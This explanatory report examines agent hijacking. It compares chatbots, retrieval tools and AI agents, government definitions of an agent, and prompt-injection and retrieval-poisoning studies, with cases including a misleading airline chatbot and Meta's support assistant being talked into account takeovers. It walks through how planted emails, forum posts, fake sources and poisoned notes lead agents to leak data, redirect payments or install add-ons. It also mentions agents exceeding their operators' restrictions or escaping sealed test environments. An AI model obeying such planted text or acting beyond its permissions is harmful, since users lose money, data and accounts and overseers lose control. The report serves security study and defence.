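# Agent hijacking as a security category: AI agents that act on the world, compared with chatbots and retrieval tools

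## What are chatbots, retrieval tools and AI agents made of?

Agent hijacking is an attack on AI agents, which are AI systems that can take actions such as sending email, deleting files or moving money. An attacker plants text in something the agent will read, such as an email or a web page, and the text leads the agent to carry out the attacker's task. Government security bodies have begun to treat this threat separately from the security of chatbots, which only converse, and of retrieval tools, which look things up and answer from what they find. All three kinds of system can run on the same language model, and all can end up with an attacker's text in their input. They differ in the ordinary software around the model and in what that software does with the model's output.

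### The model and its context window

A language model is a program that turns input text into output text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the steps in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Software first translates the input into tokens, which are integers that index into the model's vocabulary. The model uses these to generate new tokens one after another, and software translates the new tokens back into text. A model on its own does nothing else, so it can output "I have paid the invoice" without having paid it.

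Training fixes what a model knows, so the input has to include any newer or private information the model needs. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a client's files and yesterday's news as examples. The amount of such material is limited by the context window, which is the maximum number of tokens the model can use in one call, counting both input and output. The text in the window at a given moment is the model's context.

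Several parties write that text. The developer's part, the system prompt, describes the model's job in plain language. The text may then include tool descriptions, the conversation so far, the user's new message and any documents that software has fetched. Codex also adds a note on file permissions and another naming the current working folder before the user's first message. Codex's requests to the model are stateless, meaning each must contain everything the model needs. The software therefore resends the earlier conversation with every new message, and the context keeps growing.

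All of this reaches the model as one stream. OpenAI's interface labels each item with a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in falling order of priority) to indicate how much weight it should carry, but the label doesn't guarantee that the model will treat the item accordingly. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that this is because a model only predicts the most likely next token from the text so far and has no inherent distinction between instructions and data. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a catalogue of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, trace many of the security flaws in model-based applications to this lack of separate channels for instructions and data. Developers can train a model to prioritise instructions over data, which David C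 expects to reduce the risk but never remove it.

### Scaffolding, tools and the agent loop

Scaffolding software is the ordinary program around the model that feeds it text, runs the tool calls that appear in its output and returns the results. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this program the "harness" and describes an agent as a model plus a harness. Even a plain chatbot needs some scaffolding to store the conversation and send it back to the model with each new message.

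A tool is a function that the scaffolding lets the model call. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for programmers building on its Claude models, describes this as a contract. The programmer writes a description of each tool and its arguments. Codex's shell tool, for example, takes a command, a working folder and a time limit. The scaffolding passes these descriptions to the model with the rest of the input. To use a tool, the model outputs a structured request with the tool's name and arguments, and the scaffolding runs the function. According to the guide, "The model never runs anything on its own." The model receives the tool's description and later its result, but not its code.

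The developer therefore limits what a model's output can do by choosing its tools. Some tools only fetch information, while others alter external state, meaning anything outside the AI system that its actions can change in a lasting way, such as files, accounts, messages sent or money moved. *EmailBench* (2026), a test of agents that manage Microsoft Outlook, provides list, search and get tools for reading, and create, update, delete and send tools for writing.

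An AI agent is a generative model plus scaffolding software and tools, able to choose and carry out actions with little or no human direction of each step. (The official US wording, in CAISI's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), is close to this; CAISI is the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.) The choosing and carrying out happen in a cycle, the agent loop:

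1. The scaffolding assembles the context from the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the user's request, and sends it to the model.
2. The model's output either proposes one or more tool calls or gives a final message.
3. If there is a proposed call, the scaffolding runs it.
4. The scaffolding adds the result to the context and sends the longer context back to the model.
5. The cycle repeats from step 2 until an output contains no tool call. The scaffolding then shows that output to the user.

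The number of rounds varies widely. *EmailBench* stops its agents after 15, while Bolin notes that a coding agent could make hundreds of tool calls in response to a single message, enough to exhaust the context window. To avoid this, Codex replaces the accumulated context with a shorter version once it passes a set length.

A person reviews the action between steps 2 and 3 only if the developer adds an approval step. In the mailbox experiment of *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), the scaffolding ran every deletion without one. The user had told the agent to wait for permission before deleting anything, but that instruction was only text in the context, and the delete tool worked whether or not the model followed it.

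One pass of the loop also has a compact formal description, in *AgentSentry* (2026), a paper on defending agents. Let $c$ be the context and $o$ the state of the outside environment: the inbox, the calendar, the file system, third-party services. The model maps the context to an action, $a = T_{\text{LLM}}(c)$, and the whole pass is

$$T(c,o) = \big(T_{\text{int}}(a,c),\; T_{\text{ext}}(a,o)\big).$$

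Here $T_{\text{int}}$ adds the tool's result to the context, and $T_{\text{ext}}$ applies the action's effects to the world. (The result also depends on $o$, which the notation leaves implicit.) The model's choice of action depends only on $c$, so anyone who can get text into the context can influence the action. A chatbot with no tools fits the same formula, with $T_{\text{ext}}$ leaving $o$ unchanged whatever the model outputs.

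### Retrieval-augmented generation

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means looking up documents and adding them to a model's input so the model can answer from them. It has three steps: index, fetch and answer. Lewis and colleagues introduced the term in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), and Tang and colleagues now call RAG the default way to give a model knowledge it did not acquire in training.

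Indexing happens before anyone asks a question. A program cuts the documents into chunks, and a second model, the embedding model, turns each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers that captures the chunk's meaning. Passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. The program stores the vectors in a database. Cutting documents into chunks of a fixed length is fast, but it can split a passage in the middle of a thought.

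When a question comes in, the fetch step turns it into a vector of the same kind and selects the few chunks with the nearest vectors. Some systems match the words themselves, an older technique that still works well and needs little computation but misses passages that make the same point in other words. In the answer step, as *Improving Contextual Retrieval for Long Documents using Semantic Chunking and Hybrid Retrieval* (2026) describes it, the program joins the fetched passages to the question, and the model writes its response from the combined prompt. The prompt now contains text by outside authors alongside the developer's instructions, and the user hasn't read that text first.

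In a plain RAG system, the designer fixes the order of these steps in advance. An agent can use retrieval too. The difference, according to Tang and colleagues, is that an agent's model chooses at run time whether to retrieve, what to look for and how often. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) lists retrieval as an optional step inside the agent loop. A search function therefore doesn't show whether a system is an agent or a retrieval tool in the narrow sense, which fetches information, answers and stops.

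### One mailbox, three systems

Suppose a user comes back from a week's leave to forty unread emails and wants help with them. The emails include a $900 invoice from a regular supplier that is due on Friday, a colleague's request to move a meeting, and twelve newsletters. A chatbot, a retrieval tool and an AI agent could all use the same language model.

With a chatbot, the user copies a few of the emails into the chat window. The model outputs a summary and a draft reply to the colleague. To use the draft, the user has to copy it into the mail program and send it.

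A retrieval tool has an index of the whole mailbox, so the user doesn't have to paste anything. The user asks what is urgent, the scaffolding fetches the invoice and the colleague's message, and the answer gives Friday as the due date. This system can draw on far more private text than the chatbot, including old mail the user has forgotten.

The agent has tools. *Lost in Context Compaction* gives a realistic set for a mailbox: list emails in batches of up to 25 with their full text, read one email, move one to the trash, send one, and look up a contact. The agent in this example also has a tool for making payments. Its first two calls list all forty emails, which puts their full text in the context. It then makes further calls to pay the invoice, send the colleague a reply that accepts the new time, and delete the newsletters one by one. Its last output contains no tool call and is a short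 report to the user.

| At the end | Chatbot | Retrieval tool | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user receives | A summary and a draft | An answer | A report of finished work |
| Unread mail | 40 messages | 40 messages | None; 12 messages in the trash |
| Sent mail | Nothing new | Nothing new | One reply in the user's name |
| Bank balance | As before | As before | $900 lower |

Some of the agent's changes are more serious than others. The user can recover the newsletters from the trash but cannot take back a reply the colleague has read, and recovering a mistaken payment would depend on the supplier or the bank. The user might never notice a smaller change. The listing tool in *Lost in Context Compaction* marks every message it returns as read, so this agent would have altered the mailbox before doing anything most people would call an action.

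### Prompt injection

The forty emails are untrusted data, meaning input that someone other than the user or the system's operator could have written. Applications put such text in the same prompt as the developer's instructions, and prompt injection, a term that dates from 2022, exploits this to make the attacker's words function as instructions too. In direct prompt injection, the person using the system types them in. In indirect prompt injection, a third party hides them in data that the model will read, and the user is often the victim. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect form. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker typed the instructions, but Greshake and colleagues placed them in material that an application was likely to retrieve and showed that the attack worked against Microsoft's Bing Chat, among other systems. David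 C gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains hidden text telling the recruiter's screening model to approve it. In the mailbox example, the attacker needs only the user's email address. A message with planted instructions reaches the chatbot if the user pastes it, the retrieval tool if a search matches it, and the agent as soon as it lists the unread mail. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* classes the attack as agent hijacking when such instructions make an agent take unintended, harmful actions.

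### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineers have long sorted the damage from attacks by three goals. *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a submission to CAISI from the AI company Perplexity, applies the same three goals to agents.

Confidentiality means that only authorized people can read private data. An attacker can break it by planting an email that gets the agent to forward the user's bank statements to an outside address. Vassilev and colleagues describe this type of attack on a model built into an email program. Moving private data to a place where an attacker can read it is called exfiltration.

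Integrity means that data and actions stay correct. If the planted email leads the agent to pay the $900 into the attacker's account, the attack has broken integrity, although no secret has leaked. Integrity also covers answers, so planted text that makes a retrieval tool give the user a false due date breaks it too, even though the mailbox is unchanged.

Availability means that systems stay usable. Vassilev and colleagues note that a very short injected instruction can make a model do a time-consuming task before it answers the request. Li and colleagues note that agents can also get stuck repeating the same actions. A mailbox agent caught in such a loop might keep rereading one email thread and miss the Friday deadline on a supplier's invoice.

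## What makes a system an AI agent for security purposes?

On 8 January 2026, CAISI published a request for information in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, asking developers, deployers and security researchers 24 questions about securing AI agents. CAISI described what an agent consists of, then limited the request to agents that can make lasting changes outside themselves. Anthropic's definition and one that three US agencies published in October have no such limit, so they cover more systems.

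### The definition, clause by clause

An agent system, as CAISI defines it, has "at least one generative AI model", meaning a model that produces new content such as text or code. This excludes a scheduled bank transfer, which involves no model, and a spam filter that only scores messages. An agent system can have several models. CAISI adds that it may also contain multiple sub-agents and software to coordinate them, and treats all of this as one system.

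Treating the arrangement as one system matters for security. If one sub-agent only reads web pages and another can pay bills, the first looks harmless on its own, but its output becomes the second's input. Li and colleagues warn that an agent with few privileges can induce a more privileged one to carry out sensitive operations, bypassing access controls that would have applied if a single agent had done the whole job.

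The next clause requires "scaffolding software that equips the model with tools". As in the mailbox example, the software around the model makes the system an agent. A company can turn a chatbot into an agent by connecting a single tool, without retraining the model. Anyone checking whether a product is an agent therefore needs its list of tools, and the name of the model won't help much. CAISI also asks how threats vary with the model's capability, the scaffolding, the tools and where the system runs.

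The tools must allow "a range of discretionary actions". CAISI does not define "discretionary", which ordinarily describes a choice left to the judgment of whoever acts. Li and colleagues' contrast between agents and traditional software helps clarify the term. Traditional software mostly follows a workflow its developers wrote in advance, while an agent can take a high-level goal, decide on the intermediate steps, choose which tools to call and base each action on the results of the last.

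The $900 invoice from the mailbox example shows what difference this makes. A scheduled payment program sends a fixed sum to a stored account on a fixed date, and nothing anyone writes in an email will change that. The mailbox agent reads the invoice and works out the payee and the amount from the text. Its discretion is what makes it useful with invoices nobody planned for, and it is also what lets a stranger's email affect where the money goes. Li and colleagues add that such behaviour is harder to check in advance, because nobody can easily list the states the system might reach. (One tool is enough to give a range of actions. A model with only a send tool still chooses the recipient, the wording and whether to send at all.)

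Later in the notice, CAISI limits the scope of responses to agents "capable of taking actions that affect external state", which it explains as "persistent changes outside of the AI agent system itself". The background section had already described agents as taking actions that have an impact on real-world systems or environments, and the scope clause adds that the changes must be persistent.

Three words in the clause need some care:

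- "Capable" is about what the system could do. A mailbox agent whose owner only ever asks for summaries is still in scope if its send tool is connected.
- "Persistent" has no stated duration, but it can't mean irreversible, since CAISI also asks about ways to undo or roll back an agent's unwanted actions. A newsletter moved to the trash is a persistent change even though the user can get it back.
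- "Outside" depends on where the system ends, and CAISI doesn't draw that boundary.

### Two tests

Together, these passages contain two tests, one for external effect and one for autonomous operation. The external-effect test is in the scope clause. The autonomy test is spread across the description of agents as taking "autonomous actions", the word "discretionary", and the clause that excludes chatbots and retrieval systems "not orchestrated to act autonomously".

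The mailbox agent passes both tests, but some systems pass only one. The scheduled payment program moves money, which is an external effect, but no model decides anything. A research assistant that chooses its own searches and then writes a summary operates autonomously but has no external effect.

A little notation makes this more exact. What follows is a reading of the notice, since CAISI gives no formula and does not number its tests. Let $s$ be the state of the world outside the system before a tool call, and let $x$ be the arguments that the model supplies, such as a recipient and a message. The tool $t$ takes the world to a new state

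$$s' = t(s, x).$$

A tool is read-only if calling it never changes the state, whatever the starting state and arguments. A system is in scope if the model can call at least one tool that can make a lasting change to the state, without a person deciding each call.

"At least one" means that a single writing tool is enough, so a system with a hundred read-only tools comes into scope when a developer adds one that can send a message. "In every case" matters because a tool's name or usual purpose can mislead. The mailbox tool that lists messages sounds read-only, but it also marks them as read. In its response to CAISI's request, Anthropic (2026) gives the example of an agent without email access that finds it can relay a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation. A developer who thought of the calendar tool only as a way to book meetings would miss that effect.

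A system can still count as an agent if a person approves only some of its calls. If the mailbox agent must ask before it pays anyone but can delete newsletters without asking, it is in scope because of the deletions. CAISI's notice lists approvals for consequential actions among the controls that might protect agents, so CAISI evidently expects systems with some approval steps to count as agents.

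A system is out of scope under the formula if a person has to approve every call that changes anything. That exclusion may be too generous, since a user can click "approve" without reading. Such a product would also be unusual. Anthropic argues that requiring approval for every action removes much of the efficiency gain, and that the person might as well do the task directly.

### Four tools

A search tool is the clearest example of a read-only tool, but the company that runs the search engine probably logs the query, so strictly speaking $s'$ differs from $s$. If such records counted as changes, hardly any online tool would be read-only, and the test would be of little use. It is more sensible to ignore routine logging and count only changes to things people use or rely on, such as files, accounts and messages. The test then misses the risk that a query can itself carry private text to whoever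 runs the server.

Sending an email clearly counts as acting on the world, since it leaves a message in someone else's mailbox. If the model can send email without a person deciding whether each message goes out, the system is an agent for security purposes, whatever its other tools do.

A tool that runs commands is harder to judge because its effect depends on the command. Listing the files in a folder changes nothing, but deleting the folder does. A read-only tool can never change anything, so this tool is not read-only, even if nearly all the commands in a typical session only look things up. The answer may change if the commands run in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment that the developer can throw away afterwards, because changes made there don't last or affect anything outside it. Anthropic similarly argues that a coding assistant confined to a sandbox needs less protection than an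 agent that can alter a company's live systems. The sandbox has to be closed, because commands that can reach the internet can change things there.

Many agents also keep notes for themselves, such as a user's preferences or a method that worked last time. These notes persist, but they are inside the system, so writing one leaves the outside world unchanged ($s' = s$), and a note-writing tool alone does not bring a system into scope. But if the notes are stored in a file that colleagues also read and act on, they are part of the outside world.

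Notes still matter in a system that is in scope for another reason. Anthropic describes an attack in which someone plants misleading content in a document, and the agent saves it to its notes during routine work and acts on it much later. Any software that screens incoming text checked the document when it arrived, but the agent is relying on its own notes when it acts. So the formula can show whether a system belongs in the category, but it is a poor guide to which tools need protecting, because a tool that changes nothing outside the system can still be used to set up an attack through one that does.

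### What the notice was for

None of this is a legal definition. CAISI, part of the standards agency NIST, issued the notice under laws that let NIST support research on measurement and collect scientific information. The notice created no duties or penalties. Replies were voluntary, and the comment period closed on 9 March 2026. CAISI said only that the responses may inform its later work, including evaluations and technical guidelines.

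The scope clause was meant to keep the replies on one subject. Besides chatbots and retrieval systems, CAISI excluded general information on the security of generative AI and comments on people using agents to carry out cyberattacks. NIST already had a separate draft guideline on misuse. CAISI would still accept material on any of these subjects if it bore directly on the security of agents. Falling outside the scope doesn't make a product safe or change its maker's legal obligations.

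Even so, three agencies reused the consultation's sentence about models, scaffolding and tools almost unchanged nine months later.

### The October 2026 definition

The later document uses different vocabulary. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that President Trump had signed an executive order on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence". Federal agencies now write "super intelligence", or SI. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order applies to letters, websites, reports and policy documents but exempts old rules, contracts and grants. The order also gives SI the meaning that US law already gave AI, although Trump's science adviser had 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress. An "SI agent" in a document from October therefore means the same as an "AI agent" in one from January.

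CAISI also changed its name, and by October it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its role is still largely voluntary cooperation with industry. Its NIST page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists guidelines, help with voluntary standards, and voluntary agreements with developers among its tasks.

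CAISSI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote the October document, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026). It gives ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. It defines an agent as a system that works toward a set goal, takes in information and can "autonomously execute actions" in an environment. It then repeats the sentence on scaffolding but adds the word "typically", so that agent systems "typically" consist of a generative model, scaffolding and tools.

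That word makes the listed parts typical rather than required. A warehouse robot run by a model that generates no content might qualify under the October definition, but CAISI's January wording excludes it. The larger change is that the October definition drops the persistence test. An agent has to execute actions in an environment, but those actions need not have a lasting effect on anything outside the system. The research assistant with only a search tool clearly fits this definition.

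The agencies don't explain the omission, but the document's purpose suggests a reason. NIST, NSA and CISA want developers to prepare for what they call control incidents, in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise the operator's restrictions. Such an incident "may or may not affect an external party", and the agencies ask developers to track near-misses too. During training and evaluation, agents often work in test environments that their developers have tried to seal off. A developer who applied the persistence test strictly might conclude that such an agent was out of scope until it escaped, and so start preparing too late.

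Hijacking isn't the main subject of that document. If an agent acts on an attacker's planted instructions, the agencies count the action as instructed, so they do not treat the attack as the primary cause of a control incident. The January and October definitions use mostly the same words but support work on different dangers, so the October text doesn't show that CAISI has abandoned its earlier test.

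### Other definitions in use

Anthropic told CAISI that "AI agent" has no rigorous, settled definition and that "in some ways, this is a healthy sign", because developers are still trying out very different designs. Its examples are assistants that run code, agents that browse the web, coding agents and groups of agents that work in parallel. These differ in their structure, their relationship to the user and the security controls that suit them. Anthropic worries that overly prescriptive rules would fix particular designs in place before anyone knows which work best.

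Anthropic sells agents, so it has a commercial interest in loose definitions, but its argument has some merit. A definition tied to one design would miss the next one, and CAISI's wording is open to this objection where it requires a generative model. The external-effect test is less open to it, because it depends on what a system can change and hardly at all on how the system works inside. Anthropic does, however, ask CAISI to develop shared terms for the ways agents fail, since measurements and standards will be hard to build without them.

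In its own response, Anthropic used a working definition of an agent as any AI system able to "determine what actions to take and then take them", using outside tools and services to reach a user's goals. "Determine" corresponds to CAISI's autonomy test. "Take them" is weaker than CAISI's external-effect test, because running a search is also an action. Yet Anthropic relies on a very similar test when it explains that prompt injection is more serious in agents because it can lead to a bad action with real-world impact rather than just a bad answer.

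The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, defines AI agents almost entirely by their autonomy. Its *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), an assessment of how attackers and defenders use AI, describes agents as systems that create content and can also "operate autonomously", handling complex tasks and adjusting their decisions as conditions change. The definition does not require tools, scaffolding or an outside effect. In one of GAO's examples, from June 2026, an attacker used a group of agents to test malicious code against security products. The agents ran their attacks in test environments, so a definition that strictly required persistent outside effects might have excluded the systems GAO wanted to discuss.

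The table applies the four definitions to five systems. The entries interpret the wording of the definitions, and none of the bodies has ruled on these cases.

| System | CAISI (scope of the request) | NIST, NSA and CISA | Anthropic | GAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox agent that can send and pay | Included | Included | Included | Included |
| Research assistant with only a search tool | Left out | Included | Included | Included |
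| Agent under test in a sealed network | Left out if the seal holds | Included | Included | Included |
| Warehouse robot with a non-generative model | Left out | Possibly included | Probably included | Unclear |
| Scheduled bank transfer | Left out | Left out | Left out | Left out |

Everyone agrees on how to classify the mailbox agent and the bank transfer. They disagree about systems that choose their own steps but change nothing lasting, or that lack the usual kind of model. CAISI's narrower scope is useful for studying hijacking because it picks out the systems through which an attacker can move money or delete files. It is less suited to attacks that steal information, because the research assistant might have access to private documents and could reveal them in its searches without changing any files.

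### A separate index for attacks on agents

NIST has also begun to list attacks on agents separately. On 9 November 2026 it released a draft new edition of its attack catalogue, by Vassilev and colleagues, which adds a separate index for attacks on agentic systems to the one for attacks on AI systems. In its announcement, NIST (2026) describes the draft as focused on attacks on agentic systems and their mitigations. Comments are due by 18 December.

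Agents were less prominent in the 2025 edition. In a presentation on that edition, Vassilev listed them among several updates to the generative AI material, alongside supply chain attacks and benchmark datasets. NIST also added an index of attacks and mitigations for the first time in that edition. Vassilev explained that an index lets people refer to individual attacks precisely and helps companies build products that check compliance. A separate index for agents could let a buyer specify which attacks a supplier must test an agent against.

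The announcement does not define an agentic system, so it is unclear whether NIST will sort systems by their lasting effects, as CAISI did in January, or by their ability to act in an environment, as the three agencies did in October. That choice would determine which index applies to the research assistant with only a search tool.

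## Why do retrieval tools and customer-service bots fall outside?

In its January notice, CAISI said it was not seeking material on chatbots or RAG systems "that are not orchestrated to act autonomously". A chatbot or RAG system that a developer has set up to act on its own can therefore still be in scope, whatever the company calls it.

CAISI does not mention customer-service bots. Companies use that label for anything from a page of scripted answers to an assistant that can close an account. A bot that can only answer questions falls outside the category for the same reason a RAG system does. Such bots are often RAG systems that search the company's help pages.

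### A planted document in a retrieval tool

Suppose an airline runs a support bot that answers questions using its help pages and customer forum. An attacker posts a forum message claiming that refunds now go through a different website, which is a copy of the airline's site that collects card numbers.

1. The indexing program adds the message to the bot's database, as it does with every other post.
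2. A customer asks how to get a refund. The search picks the five chunks with the nearest vectors, and one of them is the attacker's. If five other chunks had been nearer, the attack would have failed here.
3. The software joins the chunks to the customer's question, which puts the attacker's text in the model's context.
4. The model writes an answer that repeats the false advice and includes the link.
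5. The software displays the answer. It has no tool call to run, so nothing more happens until the customer types again.

The attacker has changed only the answer. A planted instruction to refund $500 to a stranger would fail, because money moves only if the customer reads the answer and acts on it.

An attacker can still do harm through these systems. A false answer about a drug dose could injure someone, and a planted link can lead the reader to a page that steals from them. The model may also disclose text from its context, such as the system prompt or an internal document that the search fetched. That text normally goes only to the person asking, so an outside attacker needs a way to collect it. One way is a web address that the user's software loads automatically, as in EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot.

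### How often poisoned retrieval works

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) identified two conditions a planted text must meet to change an answer. It must resemble the question closely enough for the search to fetch it, and it must lead the model to the attacker's answer. These aims can conflict, because the text most similar to a question is the question itself, which contains no answer. They therefore built each text from a copy of the question and a short passage, written by GPT-4, that presented the false answer as fact.

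They measured the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts in which the system does what the attacker wanted:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\big[\text{LLM}(Q_i,\, E(Q_i;\, D\cup\Gamma)) = R_i\big].$$

$Q_i$ is one of $M$ questions the attacker has chosen, and $R_i$ is the false answer to it. $D$ is the original database, $\Gamma$ is the set of planted texts, and $E$ is the search that fetches the few nearest texts. The bracket is 1 if the model gives the false answer and 0 otherwise. The attacker controls only $\Gamma$, and success depends entirely on the wording of an answer.

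In the main test, Zou and colleagues chose 100 factual questions and planted five texts for each in a database of 2,681,468 texts from Wikipedia. With Google's PaLM 2 as the model, the attack succeeded on 97% of the questions. But the system fetched only five texts per question, and about 96% of those were planted, so the model had almost no other text to draw on.

The 97% is probably too high for the systems companies run now. Many add a reranker, a second model that reads each fetched passage alongside the question and keeps the best few. In *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tried the PoisonedRAG attack, which plants false facts, on Llama 3 8B, a small open model. A reranker cut the attack's success rate from 72.6% to 34.8%. For planted instructions, the rate fell from 67.2% to 2.4%. The reranker hadn't been trained to spot attacks, but Yang and colleagues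 think it works because a passage with a question pasted into it looks incoherent to a model that reads the passage and question together. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) also reports steep losses for older attacks when a system splits documents into chunks and reranks them. Both teams then designed stronger attacks for such systems, so a reranker is only a partial defence.

The usual way of counting successes can also inflate the figures. Zou and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the false answer appeared anywhere in the output. In their own tests a human check gave similar rates, but this doesn't always hold. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) ran 100 questions with one planted passage each and found the attacker's phrase in 60 of the answers. A second model, used as a judge, classified only 35 as endorsing it and nine more as uncertain. When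 they added a defence called TrustRAG, the phrase still appeared in 60 answers, but the endorsements fell to 11. Many of the defended answers mentioned the false claim to question it.

Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, moved the problem to the open web. They tested 13 models as search assistants, which choose their own searches and then write a recommendation. Each of the 44 questions, on health, finance, law or consumer technology, came with a product or service that the attacker wanted the assistant to recommend. Software between the assistant and the search engine replaced the top result, or the top three, with fabricated ones. Each model answered every question once with clean results and under six kinds of manipulation, for 308 cases in all. (A real attacker would first have to get those pages to the top of the rankings, which the test took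 for granted.)

The attacks never succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 but succeeded 31.4% of the time against Gemini 3 Flash. The method mattered as much as the model. Instructions hidden in a page's code worked in 0.3% of cases on average. A chain of fake sources, in which a review cited an official-looking page and a forum post cited both, worked in 37.2% of cases.

These models mostly ignored the hidden commands, but a false fact can mislead a model without containing any command. To reject a false fact, a model needs some way to judge its source. Training models to resist injected instructions will therefore leave much of the danger to retrieval tools in place.

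Like the research assistant with only a search tool, these systems fail CAISI's external-effect test. Chen and colleagues also ran a side test in which the recommendation was an add-on for AI agents, with an install command. When several fake sources agreed, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 accepted fabricated add-ons in 17 of 18 cases. An agent that can run commands could then install the add-on itself.

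### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A bot can do harm without an attacker by giving a wrong answer. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to the airline's bereavement page, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought an outbound ticket for C$794.98 and a return ticket for C$845.38, then applied for the reduction. Air Canada refused, although an employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

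The dispute, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told customers, which tribunal member Christopher Rivers called "a remarkable submission". Rivers found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. It owed Moffatt a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and Moffatt had lost money by reasonably relying on the chatbot's answer. Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

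Moffatt lost money, but the chatbot had not changed a booking, a fare or an account. Moffatt bought the tickets, and the airline's staff refused the refund. It is unclear whether the chatbot used a language model, since Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how it worked. Rivers didn't need to know, because the chatbot was part of the airline's website and the airline was responsible for everything on it, whether it came from a chatbot or a static page. Whether a company is liable for a system's answer is a separate question from whether the system is an agent.

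### CNAS's comparison of chatbots and agents

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, answered CAISI's request with a comparison of chatbots and agents. Hayum, Egan and Withers (2026), in *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents*, start from a "pure chatbot", which takes a message and returns a response without tools, memory or outside interactions. They list five differences:

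| | Chatbot | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Gives information for a person to act on | Carries out actions itself |
| Oversight | A person must read each output to get any value from it | May take many actions before anyone looks |
| Input | People supply it by hand | Takes in more text as it works |
| Memory | Lasts for the conversation | May outlast the task |
| Contact with other systems | A person has to copy text across | One agent's output can become another's input |

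A plain RAG system fits neither the chatbot nor the agent category. It takes in documents the user never chose, as an agent does, but a person still reads the result and decides what to do. Hayum and colleagues say in a footnote that a chatbot with web search or code execution may already count as an agent. Under CAISI's external-effect test, search is less likely to make a chatbot an agent.

Moffatt's case complicates the row on oversight. Hayum and colleagues argue that people inherently oversee a chatbot because they have to read its output. Moffatt read the answer and had no reason to doubt it, and Rivers found that customers should not have to check one part of a website against another. Reading is therefore weak protection against a plausible mistake, but it does leave time to catch one. Moffatt could have opened the link before paying, whereas an agent with a payment tool might have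 paid without leaving time to check.

### The same support bot with tools

Suppose the airline now gives its support bot more tools, one at a time.

If the bot has a tool that looks up bookings, it can tell customers when they fly and what they paid. The tool can't change anything, so the bot stays outside the category. But private records now enter the context, and if the software misidentifies the customer, the bot may reveal one customer's travel plans to another.

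A customer-service bot might fill in a refund form that an employee must approve before any money moves. The form is already a lasting change, because it sits in a queue that staff work from. On a literal reading, the bot therefore belongs in the category, even if an attacker could use this tool alone only to waste employees' time or mislead them.

A customer-service bot that can pay refunds without anyone's approval is an agent for security purposes, because the model's output moves money. If Air Canada's chatbot had worked this way, the same mistake might have sent Moffatt the refund. The airline would then have lost the money immediately, and Moffatt would have had nothing to sue over.

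A customer-service bot also falls within the category if it has tools that reset passwords or edit customer records, and it then matters who approves its actions. When an assistant works on a user's own mailbox, the user can sensibly approve each step. But a support bot talks to strangers, so the person who says yes to "Shall I change the email address on this account?" may not own the account.

### Meta's support assistant

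Attackers exploited this weakness at Meta in 2026. In March, Meta had rolled out an AI support assistant for Facebook and Instagram (Meta, 2026), which it advertised on its product page, *Customer support*, as offering "Solutions, not just suggestions". The assistant could answer questions, reset passwords and update profile settings, though at launch Meta said the last two were available on Facebook and still to come on Instagram. Meta had also begun offering the assistant to some people who were locked out of their accounts.

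At the end of May, instructions for abusing Meta's AI assistant spread on Telegram. Krebs on Security (2026) describes a video in which an attacker asks the assistant to link a new email address to someone else's Instagram account. The assistant sends a one-time code to that address, and the code lets the attacker reset the password. That weekend, vandals defaced the accounts of the Obama White House and of the US Space Force's senior enlisted leader. Some victims said they had no way to reach a human, according to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*.

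The breach began on 17 April and Meta discovered it on 31 May, according to Gizmodo's report on the company's filing in Maine. SecurityWeek reports that 20,225 people were potentially affected. The true number may be smaller, because some people who reset their passwords through the tool may have been the real account owners. The attackers said the method failed on accounts that required a second proof of identity at login.

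Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, maintains that the AI-assisted tool "worked properly". Meta blamed a bug in separate code, which failed to check that the email address given matched the one on the account. This is compatible with the press accounts. The assistant took a stranger's request, and ordinary software carried it out when it should have refused it. Meta switched the tool off the same day and said it would fix the check before relaunching.

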